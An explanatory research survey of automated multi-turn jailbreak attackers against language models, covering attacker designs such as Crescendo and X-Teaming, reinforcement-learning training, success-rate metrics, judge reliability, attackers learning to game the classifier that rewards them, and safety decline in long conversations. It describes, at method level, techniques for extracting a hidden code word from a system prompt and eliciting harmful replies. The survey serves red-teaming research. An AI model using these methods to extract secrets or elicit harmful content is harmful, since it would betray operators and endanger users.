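# Automated attackers in long multi-turn red-teaming dialogues: what they can do and where they fall short

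## What is an automated attacker, and how does it run a red-teaming conversation?

In red-teaming, people play a system's adversary and try to make it fail, so that its developers learn of a weakness before a real attacker finds it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the AI version in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that people now use the word for every sort of AI testing, when red-teaming is one phase of a larger process.

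Testers of language models mostly look for jailbreaks, conversations in which a model produces something its safety training should have prevented. People can do this well, often over several turns, but their time is expensive. An automated attacker is a language model that writes the adversarial side of the conversation in place of a human tester. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) regard such attackers as a complement to human testers, because they cover more situations and can adapt to the weaknesses of a particular model.

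Suppose, for example, that an online shop uses a customer-service model. The model's system prompt, which is the set of instructions an operator places before every conversation, contains the code word "marigold" and an instruction to keep it from customers. An attacker posing as a customer has five turns to obtain the word, where a turn is one attacker message and the model's reply. A successful attack would harm no one, and there is little room for dispute over whether the attacker has succeeded.

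The example resembles Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a password out of a guarded model. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues collected 279,000 attacks from its players. They labelled each attack by whether it extracted the password, not by how malicious it looked, because a defence that catches obvious malice may still miss a subtle attack that works. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) describes each exchange in the game as independent, with one message, one reply and one guess at the password. The shop's model is a more interesting opponent because its replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation.

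### The loop of attacker, target and judge

A red-teaming conversation has three parties. The attacker writes messages, the target (the model being tested) answers them, and a judge decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Many papers call the target the "victim".

The attacker starts with a goal in plain language, here "obtain the shop's code word", and writes an opening message. The target replies, and the attacker uses that reply to write its next message. The exchange continues until the judge records a success or the turns run out, although some systems call the judge only after the conversation ends. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) keeps separate records for the attacker and the target. The attacker's record holds its instructions, the goal, its private reasoning and every message so far. The target's record holds only the messages and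 replies, so the attacker looks like any other customer to the target.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual black-box setup, in which the attacker sees only text and has no access to the target's parameters, internal probabilities, safety filters or system prompt. In the shop example, the target can see the instruction containing "marigold" but the attacker can't. The judge needs the goal and at least one reply, and some judges get the whole conversation.

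Researchers sometimes loosen these rules. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), after an attack fails, the target writes a criticism of it in the same session, and the attacker receives that criticism before trying again on a fresh copy of the task. This may be a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but it gives the attacker information that an outsider would not have.

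*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) allows the judge to be a language model, a fixed rule or a trained classifier. In the shop example, a rule that searches each reply for "marigold" is nearly enough, though it would miss a reply that gave the word away in a riddle. Most red-teaming goals concern harmful content, where no simple rule works and the judge has to assess what the reply says.

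Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge's scores determine which attacks count as successes and can also guide an attack while it is under way. After each score, a controller chooses whether to go on to the next turn, rewrite the current message, roll back to an earlier point or give up. These choices use up a budget of turns, retries, restarts and calls to the target, and a large budget can make a mediocre attacker look effective.

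### Prompted, searching and trained attackers

The simplest automated attacker is a general-purpose language model with good instructions. Pavlova and colleagues gave theirs a goal and descriptions of seven known techniques, such as moving a request into a fictional setting. Before each message, the model writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal and a strategy for the next step. This requires no training, so testers can add a technique by describing it in ordinary prose. They do need a model that won't refuse to write attacks, and Pavlova and colleagues used one tuned to be helpful regardless of safety. Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit contains a similar attacker. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) tested it on the password game Gandalf, with GPT-4o writing the messages, and it extracted the passwords for the first four of ten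 levels.

A search attacker tries several continuations and abandons the poor ones. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) set the pattern, with three parameters: a branching factor (how many variants the attacker writes of each prompt it holds), a width (how many prompts survive each round) and a depth (the maximum number of rounds). As *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the procedure, a filter removes variants that no longer pursue the goal, the target answers the rest, an evaluator scores the answers from 0 to 10, and only the best prompts go forward. With a branching factor of 4 and a width of 10, a single round can require 40 calls to the target. This method looks for one effective prompt, but *Tempest* (2025) applies the same idea to whole conversations, so that each branch is a dialogue in progress and each level of the tree is a turn. In the shop, such an attacker might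 write four different second messages, drop the two that the target flatly refused and carry on with the others. It can do this because testers can return a model to an earlier point in a conversation.

The third approach is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which updates the model itself according to which attacks work. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 397 example conversations. They then trained it against a frozen 1-billion-parameter target in conversations of up to five turns. During this training, the attacker generated four candidate messages at each turn, and the system pruned malformed or off-topic branches. Without this search at test time, the attacker still averaged an 81.5% success rate across twelve targets, nearly all of them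 larger than the one it had trained against. Most of the computation goes into training, and each test afterwards needs only a small model and a handful of messages.

### Reading the replies or planning ahead

An adaptive attacker writes each message after reading the target's last reply, but an attacker can also write the entire script before the conversation begins. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, train an attacker to do this, and the system then sends the messages in order regardless of how the target replies.

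A scripted attacker can't adjust to the target's replies, so its third message might thank the model for a hint it never gave. Feng and colleagues chose scripts anyway, partly because training takes less compute when the attacker explores only its own messages rather than every combination of messages and replies. Scripts also resist what they call intent drift, in which a target's polite deflections gradually lead the attacker to a harmless subject. With one conversation per goal, their attacker succeeded on 80.1% of goals in AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, averaged over three target models.

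Adaptivity is therefore separate from training. Feng and colleagues' attacker is trained but follows a script, while Pavlova and colleagues' attacker adapts without having been trained. Some of the methods that Zhang and colleagues class as planned in advance are partly adaptive, because they rewrite a planned message if it fails.

"Adaptive" also has an older meaning in computer security. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack is one that someone designs after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how that defence works. A fixed script could be adaptive in this sense, while an attacker that reads every reply might not be, because it might know nothing about the defence.

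### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1* defines the key terms, most of which apply fairly easily to red-teaming.

The state is the goal plus the conversation so far. The action is the attacker's next message, though Guo and colleagues also count the private reasoning that precedes it. The policy is the attacker model, which assigns a probability to every message it might write in a given state. A trajectory is the full record of one conversation. Strictly, a state should include everything relevant, and the attacker sees only part of it because the shop's system prompt is hidden. OpenAI calls such a partial view an observation, but notes that the field often uses "state" for both.

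The reward is the judge's score, and research groups define it differently. Guo and colleagues give a conversation a reward of 1 if a classifier scores any reply above 0.5 for harmfulness, and 0 otherwise. Padmakumar and colleagues use three levels: a low reward for output that contains no readable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high one for success. In *MJ*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) subtract a point whenever the attacker refuses to write an attack, which models with some safety training still do.

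A raw reward says little on its own. If the shop's model gives hints to everyone, extracting a hint is no achievement. Training therefore relies on the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average from the same position. Older methods estimate that average with a second model, called a value model, often as large as the attacker. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. For attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *R*, the advantage is

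$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the attacker writes four alternative opening messages to the shop's model, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the secret it reveals. The mean score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is also 0.3.

| Target's reply | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
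|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| Admits that a code word exists | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Admits that a code word exists | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Gives all but the last letter | 0.8 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

Training now makes the fourth message more probable and the other three less probable. GRPO limits the size of each training step and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. In this single-turn form, every token (word fragment) in a message receives the same advantage.

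The two middle messages get negative advantages even though they got something out of the target, because each attempt is compared only with the others in its group. If the target had refused every other attempt, the same 0.2 would have earned a positive advantage. If all four attempts score zero, every numerator is zero and the group provides no training signal, which is a problem when successes are rare. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this dependence on the group is why people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than related methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Guo and colleagues used 32 per goal.

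The exact figures also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The table divides the summed squares by four, the number of samples. Statisticians often divide by one less than that, which would shrink the top advantage from 1.67 to 1.44 but leave the ranking of the attempts the same. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, group size, and the diversity of rewards among the things that affect the estimate.

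### Attack success rates

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals on which the judge records at least one success. If the attacker faces 100 shops, each with a different code word, and obtains 40 of the code words, its ASR is 40%. ASR@k allows k separate conversations for each goal and counts the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds. Park and colleagues add the maximum number of turns as a subscript, so their ASR₅@3 means three conversations of up to five turns each.

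ASR@k depends heavily on k. Pavlova and colleagues reported an ASR@10 of 97% against Llama 3.1. An attacker that won only 30% of its conversations could reach the same figure if its chances were equal on every goal and its attempts were independent, because the probability of losing ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%. That attacker would still have found a real weakness on nearly every goal. A developer who wants to know whether a flaw exists may find ASR@10 sufficient, but one who wants to know how often a single determined user would succeed needs ASR@1.

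Researchers also differ over which reply counts. Pavlova and colleagues accept an unsafe reply anywhere in the conversation, while Feng and colleagues judge only the last one. The number of conversations allowed and the choice of which replies count can together change the success rate substantially. Against the same Llama target and the same 200 requests, Park and colleagues' attacker scored 99.5% when it had three conversations and any reply could count, and 73.2% when it had one conversation and only the final reply could count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, rest on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared.

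### Who manipulates whom

Social engineering is the security term for manipulating people to get what one wants, typically by gathering information about them, winning their trust and then exploiting it. AI researchers use the same name for two kinds of evaluation, which are easy to confuse because both consist of manipulative dialogue.

In one kind, the target is the AI system, as in the shop example. The attack can do more harm when that system is an agent, a model that can use software tools as well as talk. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) defines such an attack as a multi-turn dialogue meant to make an agent carry out tool calls that lose money or leak sensitive information. The attacker knows a few facts about the agent's user and can reach the agent only through outside message channels. It cannot alter the system prompt or what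 the tools return, so a harmful action happens only if the agent, under pressure, decides to take it.

In the other kind, the evaluation tests whether the model under test can manipulate people into acting against their interest. In the shop example, the roles would be reversed, so only a new employee would know the code word and the customer-service model would try to coax it out of them.

Each kind has a human role that a language model might fill. Where an AI system is at risk of manipulation, an automated attacker could replace the human tester who plays the con artist. Where a person is at risk, a simulated victim, which is a language model playing that person, could replace the human participant. The two substitutions need different evidence. If an automated attacker extracts "marigold", the leak is real no matter who wrote the messages, but the attacker may have missed leaks that a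 human tester would have found. A simulated employee giving up the word is evidence about real employees only to the extent that the model reacts as they would.

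## What makes one automated attacker succeed more often than another?

Papers that introduce a new attacker usually report that it beats older ones. These comparisons are often uneven because each attacker keeps its own limits on messages and retries, and sometimes its own judge. Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to hold these conditions constant and see which differences between attackers remained.

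One study ran five published attackers on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. All five work by prompting a general-purpose model. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages and GPT-4o judged the results in every case, so no attacker used a more capable model than the others.

Two of the five attackers adapt as they go. Crescendo opens with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the goal, building on what the target has already said. X-Teaming drafts several plans, each with a persona and a setting, then follows one and adjusts it based on the replies. The other three write their messages in advance but can rewrite one that fails. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door prepare a sequence of messages that moves closer to the goal step by step, while ActorBreaker approaches the goal through people or things connected with it.

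### Taking an attacker apart

MT-JailBench divides every attacker into five modules. In the shop example, the *strategy* might be to pose as a customer who has lost a voucher. *Message generation* turns that idea into messages. If the shop's model refuses, *refinement* rewrites the failed message while keeping its purpose. The other two modules are the *judge* and *flow control*, which decides how to spend the budget.

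The modules are interchangeable, so researchers can combine one attacker's message generator with another's flow control and see what changes. Before trying this, Zhang and colleagues dealt with the budget and the choice of judge, which have little to do with how good an attacker's messages are.

### How many tries the attacker gets

MT-JailBench measures an attacker's budget in interactions. One interaction is a message to the target, the reply, and the decision about what to do next, so a retry uses up an interaction without adding a turn. Conversations can't exceed five turns under either budget, so the larger budget only gives the attacker more chances to try again.

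Under the generous budget, each attacker runs roughly as designed, with up to 50 interactions. X-Teaming can try ten plans and ActorBreaker five approaches. Under the limited budget, an attacker has 10 interactions and at most three retries per turn. It also can't restart, so X-Teaming has to succeed with its first plan.

On GPT-5, the smaller budget cut Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming's from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Crescendo never switches to a new plan, so the smaller budget only removed some of its retries. On GPT-4o, its success rate was five percentage points higher with the smaller budget. That difference is probably chance, and it gives a rough idea of how much these figures vary from run to run.

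Neither budget is the correct one, but a success rate under the generous budget partly measures persistence. If some attackers can persist longer than others, that rate doesn't show which of them writes better messages.

Rankings can also change as attackers are allowed more calls to the target. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attackers at equal numbers of calls. Each call carried one message and no conversation history, so the results concern single-message attacks. One of the attackers, Best-of-N, resends a request with small random changes. Against a small Llama 3.1 model, the tree search described earlier was ahead of Best-of-N after five calls, by 60.5% to 43.5%, but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 calls, by 96.0% to 91.5%. On average across five targets, Best-of-N beat six of the seven methods that use a language model to write attacks.

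Repetition does well because even a small chance of success adds up over many tries, as it does in ASR@k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger reversal. A rewriting attack led a fixed fictional template by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when both were limited to five responses per goal. However, this change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

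An attacker's success rate and the number of calls it makes to the target don't show how much computation it uses. The best attacker in *Fair ASR* needed only about four target calls per request, but it made many calls to its own model before sending anything. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports two attackers with the same 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 70B, one of which used 26 model calls per test case and the other 762.

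*GPT-Red* (2026) compares an attacker trained by self-play, also called GPT-Red, with GPT-5.5 at the same number of calls to the target model. GPT-Red had the higher success rate. It also tended to make more calls when it could, so a comparison that didn't match the number of calls would have exaggerated its lead.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Zhang and colleagues then rescored the conversations from the generous budget, counting a success only if three judges agreed. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Chain of Attack's fell from 92.5% to 49.1%, Crescendo's by about nine percentage points, and X-Teaming's by fifteen.

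All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so the drop comes from how the instructions define success. The instructions for Chain of Attack's judge, for example, include a reply that declines the request, then offers something related, and still counts as a success. Even the two lenient judges disagreed about Foot-in-the-Door, which got less than half the success rate from Chain of Attack's judge that it got from its own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges may overfit to the attacks their designers had in mind.

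Requiring agreement isn't entirely neutral, however, because an attacker typically stops once its own judge accepts a reply. Foot-in-the-Door used a lenient judge, so it may have stopped at replies that a stricter judge would have rejected. Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker all used the strictest of the three judges, which made them less likely to stop early. Some of Foot-in-the-Door's fall may therefore reflect early stopping rather than weak messages.

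The two controls affect different attackers, as the results on GPT-5 show. The figures are percentages of the 159 goals.

| Attacker | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges agree | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
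| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Foot-in-the-Door's success depends heavily on its judge but very little on its extra tries, whereas Chain of Attack's depends on both. Crescendo moves from last place to second only because the others' success rates fall more. X-Teaming finishes ahead of Crescendo by 40 goals to 29, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Under the same conditions, Crescendo came first and X-Teaming second on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models.

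Problems with judges extend well beyond these five attackers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed one from earlier work or left it to the judge model. They then applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One classifier rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though that gap may be chance. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). A human annotator saw almost no difference between the two models.

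This reversal came from fairly ordinary errors. The first classifier missed many replies that contained fake news or fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Even with the same judge, the success rate depends on the cutoff. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as success but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a larger reversal between two Claude models. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

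Nguyen and colleagues reported the widest gap between scoring methods, for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one of the three targets, they read the 50 replies that a scoring model had picked as the best, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

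Automated judges can overstate or understate an attacker's success. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests such judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose models used as judges generally flagged fewer harmless replies, but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

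The more tries an attacker gets, the more a judge's false positives inflate its success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless replies, and that its mistakes are independent. An attacker that never obtains anything harmful would still record a success on about 18% of goals with 10 tries each, and on about 64% with 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes from 6,642 human labels that Best-of-N, which may try thousands of variants, owes a disproportionate share of its reported success to judges' mistakes. The paper recommends multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right.

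### Attackers scored by the judge they learned from

Some attackers consult a judge during the conversation and stop as soon as it accepts a reply. If the same judge then produces the published figure, nobody has checked its verdict. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such verdicts are by rerunning the judges on the replies they had accepted. Crescendo's judge accepted 82.8% of them again, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. When Crescendo's judge reversed its verdict, 71% of the new scores were 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 80 counted as a success.

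The problem is worse when the judge also supplies the reward in training, since the attacker may learn to produce whatever that judge scores highly. A fair budget doesn't remove this risk. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) gives every multi-turn method one attempt and at most five turns, which is fair, but its attacker, TRACE, learns from the HarmBench classifier and also uses it to decide when to stop.

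Feng and colleagues retrained TRACE against GPT-5.4 and tested it on AdvBench. It scored 71.3% according to the HarmBench classifier and 8.1% according to a separate judge based on a GPT model. Their own attacker, SEMA-Auto, scored 75.8% and 76.9% under the same two judges, so the second judge wasn't harsher on every attacker. However, SEMA-Auto's training reward came from GPT-4.1, a model related to the second judge, which may have raised its score there. Its score under the HarmBench classifier is better evidence because its training didn't use that classifier.

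A success rate is thus most informative when it comes from a judge that was not used to train the attacker or decide when it should stop, and when the report states the full budget, including retries and restarts, and which replies count. The choice of which replies count can change the rate greatly. When Feng and colleagues ran GOAT, an attacker developed by Pavlova and colleagues, against a small Llama 3.1 model with one ten-turn conversation per goal, it succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests if only the last reply counted and on 66.7% if any reply did. GOAT cannot detect that it has succeeded, so it often continues until the target starts refusing again.

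A developer might reasonably prefer the higher of those two figures, because a harmful reply in the third turn is harmful whatever the target says later. Feng and colleagues prefer the lower one for comparing attackers, because counting every reply gives a long conversation many chances to succeed by luck. Either figure is defensible as long as a table uses the same one throughout.

### What the attacker itself contributes

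Zhang and colleagues controlled for budget and judge to test how each part of an attacker affects its success rate. They started from Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the target and up to 20 interactions, and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from another attacker. Changing the message generator had the largest effect, and every replacement lowered the success rate substantially. Better refinement and flow control raised it moderately.

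The two strongest generators, Crescendo's and X-Teaming's, are the only two that write each message after reading the target's last reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why these generators do well. This is plausible, but a comparison of five attackers can't establish it, because the generators differ in other ways too. The researchers also had to simplify several modules to make them fit together. For instance, Chain of Attack normally drafts several sequences and picks one, but in this experiment it had only one.

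Results for trained attackers suggest that adapting to the target's replies helps but isn't essential. In a later comparison by Feng and colleagues, their earlier attacker SEMA, which writes its whole script in advance, averaged a 74.5% success rate on AdvBench across five targets. Crescendo, a prompted attacker that reads every reply, averaged about 32% under the same judge, with one attempt per goal. SEMA-Auto, which is both trained and adaptive, averaged 82.6%. Its advantage over SEMA was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained against, at 76.0% to 54.8%. Some of that difference may come from the underlying models, because SEMA-Auto builds on Qwen and SEMA on Llama.

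X-Teaming is based on the idea that an attacker needs varied strategies. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Crescendo's and X-Teaming's message generators the same refinement and flow control, and allowed each up to 15 full runs per goal. X-Teaming used a different written plan for each run. Crescendo kept a single strategy and relied on random word choice for variety, with the temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) at 1.2. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's rate rose more slowly, but the two final rates were about the same.

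The similarity of messages across runs helps to explain this. X-Teaming's plans produced more varied opening messages than Crescendo's, but averaged over all turns the two attackers were almost equally varied. Against Llama 3 70B, average similarity was 0.756 for X-Teaming's openings and 0.784 for Crescendo's, where higher values mean less variety. Over all turns it was 0.784 for both. Different plans for the same goal apparently lead to much the same conversation after a few turns. In the shop example, a customer with a lost voucher and a journalist writing about promotions would both soon ask about the code word.

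Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's message generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combined attacker outperformed both originals on 19 of 21 targets, which supports the idea that findings about single modules carry over to new attackers. On the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, plain Crescendo did better and X-Teaming almost never succeeded. The test used only one judge, the same five-point judge that guides the attackers during the conversation, so the absolute success rates are less certain than the ranking.

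### Comparisons on newer models

MT-JailBench's four main targets, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, are no longer current. Other controlled studies have the same weakness. For example, *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) uses one fixed judge for Crescendo, GOAT and a relative of ActorBreaker, but its targets include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These experiments still show how budgets and judges distort a comparison, though their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks work on today's models.

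Feng and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They ran many of the same attackers against newer targets, including GPT-6 Astra, with one attempt per goal and the same external judges for all. The figures below are the percentages of the 159 HarmBench requests on which each attacker succeeded, according to the HarmBench classifier.

| Attacker | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
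| Crescendo | 9.4 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| X-Teaming | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 10.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SEMA-Auto, trained against each target | 53.5 | 66.0 | 38.4 |

The older attackers mostly fail, but their failure doesn't show that the targets are safe. SEMA-Auto succeeds far more often, and with ten attempts per goal its success rate reached 91.8% on GPT-5.4 and 74.2% on GPT-6 Astra. Most of that success comes from training against the target itself. A version trained only against a small Llama model reached 7.5% on GPT-5.4 and 2.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

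The comparison among the older attackers is also less tightly controlled than MT-JailBench's. Chain of Attack had five turns, X-Teaming seven, and Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door ten. Crescendo's messages came from GPT-4o, while Chain of Attack used Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. The low rates may therefore be due as much to outdated attacker models as to better defences. Repeated attempts still help against newer targets, too. In *CoFiBreak* (2026), Crescendo succeeded on 10.7% of HarmBench requests against Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt and on 40.9% with ten.

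No published study seems to have fixed the budget, the judge and the attacker's model together on late-2026 targets. Some recent projects instead hold the attack constant and vary the target. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the same search procedure to four models, looking for "universal" jailbreaks that succeed more than 75% of the time in some area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they can't show which attacker is best.

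Comparisons over time have the same problem as comparisons between attackers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points in the previous release. The benchmark's developers warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the two releases used different targets, prompts, attacks and evaluators.

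## What happens when the conversation gets longer?

Most research on multi-turn attacks concerns short conversations. Attackers typically have about five turns, in both training and testing. The ready-made dialogues in the benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026) have two to six turns. *AMT-X* (2026) uses unusually long conversations, with 12 turns and a hard limit of 15, but nine of the 12 are for preparation. Only the last phase, which has three turns, counts towards its success rate.

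One reason to stop at five turns is that further turns seem to add little. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) varied the maximum number of turns for a tree-search attacker against five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After each reply, their system also sends the target the original harmful question, with the conversation so far as context, and stops at the first success. The success rate rose with the number of turns and levelled off between three and five, so they set the limit at five.

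### Why success levels off

With five turns, Yan and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 24% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rate levelled off with most goals still unachieved. A model may comply early or not at all. But the attacker may also have run out of new approaches, or the test may have been unable to detect further gains.

The number of turns an attack needs depends on the target. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), an attacker that combines images with text needed three or four turns on average against small open models, but five to eight against GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A five-turn limit would have cut off many of its attacks on the stronger models.

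How much an attack gains from extra turns also depends on the attacker. *Reject, Remember, Retry* plots success by turn for several attackers against the same GPT-4 models. The older attackers often stop gaining early, while the paper's own attacker climbs more steeply, so the targets can't be the whole explanation. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) shows something similar for medical questions put to GPT-4.1-mini. With a live attacker, the share of unsafe replies rose from 34.8% on the first turn to 77.7% on the second, then barely changed. With fixed templates, it rose more slowly and levelled off at around 60%.

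Some plateaus come from how success is measured. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), attacks on several models succeeded more than 98% of the time by the fifth round, so the success rate had almost no room to rise. The replies still became more detailed and more damaging as the rounds went on, which a success rate doesn't measure.

A low turn limit can also hide failures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 agent scenarios with a maximum of four turns and again with a maximum of ten. In its "long-horizon instability" category, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. This was the clearest increase, though an increase is most likely to appear in a category defined by long interactions.

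Testing with five turns is therefore partly a convention. It suits attackers that are most effective early in a conversation, but it provides little evidence of how a target behaves after twenty or fifty turns.

### Conversations of 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, seem to have tested much longer conversations than anyone else this year. They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. They tested each model with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons.

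One copy of the model played the assistant, and another copy, with different instructions, played a user who kept pursuing the request without any special jailbreak technique. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The conversation continued after an unsafe reply, whereas most attackers stop once they succeed.

Salmani and Lewis measure a conversation's length by "depth", the number of individual messages after the opening prompt. A conversation of depth 11 contains six replies from the assistant, and one of depth 101 contains 51.

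For the short conversations, they had both sides write two versions of every message, which produced a tree of 2,048 conversations by depth 11. They built ten such trees for each model and request. Doubling at every message soon becomes impossible, so they ran the long conversations separately, 2,500 for each model and request. The figures below are the percentages of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

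| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at the sixth reply and 15–44% at the 51st. Most of the drop came early, averaging 47 percentage points over the first six replies and 19 over the next 45.

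This conflicts less with the plateau in *MUSE* than it seems to, because the two studies measure different things. *MUSE* measures attack success rate, which counts a goal as achieved after one success. By that measure, both requests had succeeded against all three models by the sixth reply, so the other 45 replies could not have raised the rate. Salmani and Lewis measure how often a model is unsafe at a given point in the conversation, which can keep rising long after the first failure.

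Their starting figures are less reliable than the rest. Each tree contains only two first replies, so ten trees give 20 for each model and request. A model that answered all 20 safely could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The 2,048 conversations in a tree also share their early messages, so they amount to far fewer than 2,048 independent tests. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall of 40 points or more, but both make its exact size uncertain.

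A larger limitation is that the test used only two requests and models that are small compared with the leading commercial ones. Two requests are enough to show that this decline happens, which was the aim, but not how common it is. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading commercial models. Other long tests from 2026 are shorter or have a different purpose. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, simulated users in distress talk to a chatbot for 16 turns but don't try to make it misbehave.

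### Milder messages, worse replies

The classifier also labelled the user's messages. Early in the conversation, many of these messages were unsafe while the assistant's replies were mostly safe. Later, the replies were unsafe more often than the user's messages. After about 15 to 20 turns, roughly half or more of the user's messages were labelled safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the replies kept getting worse.

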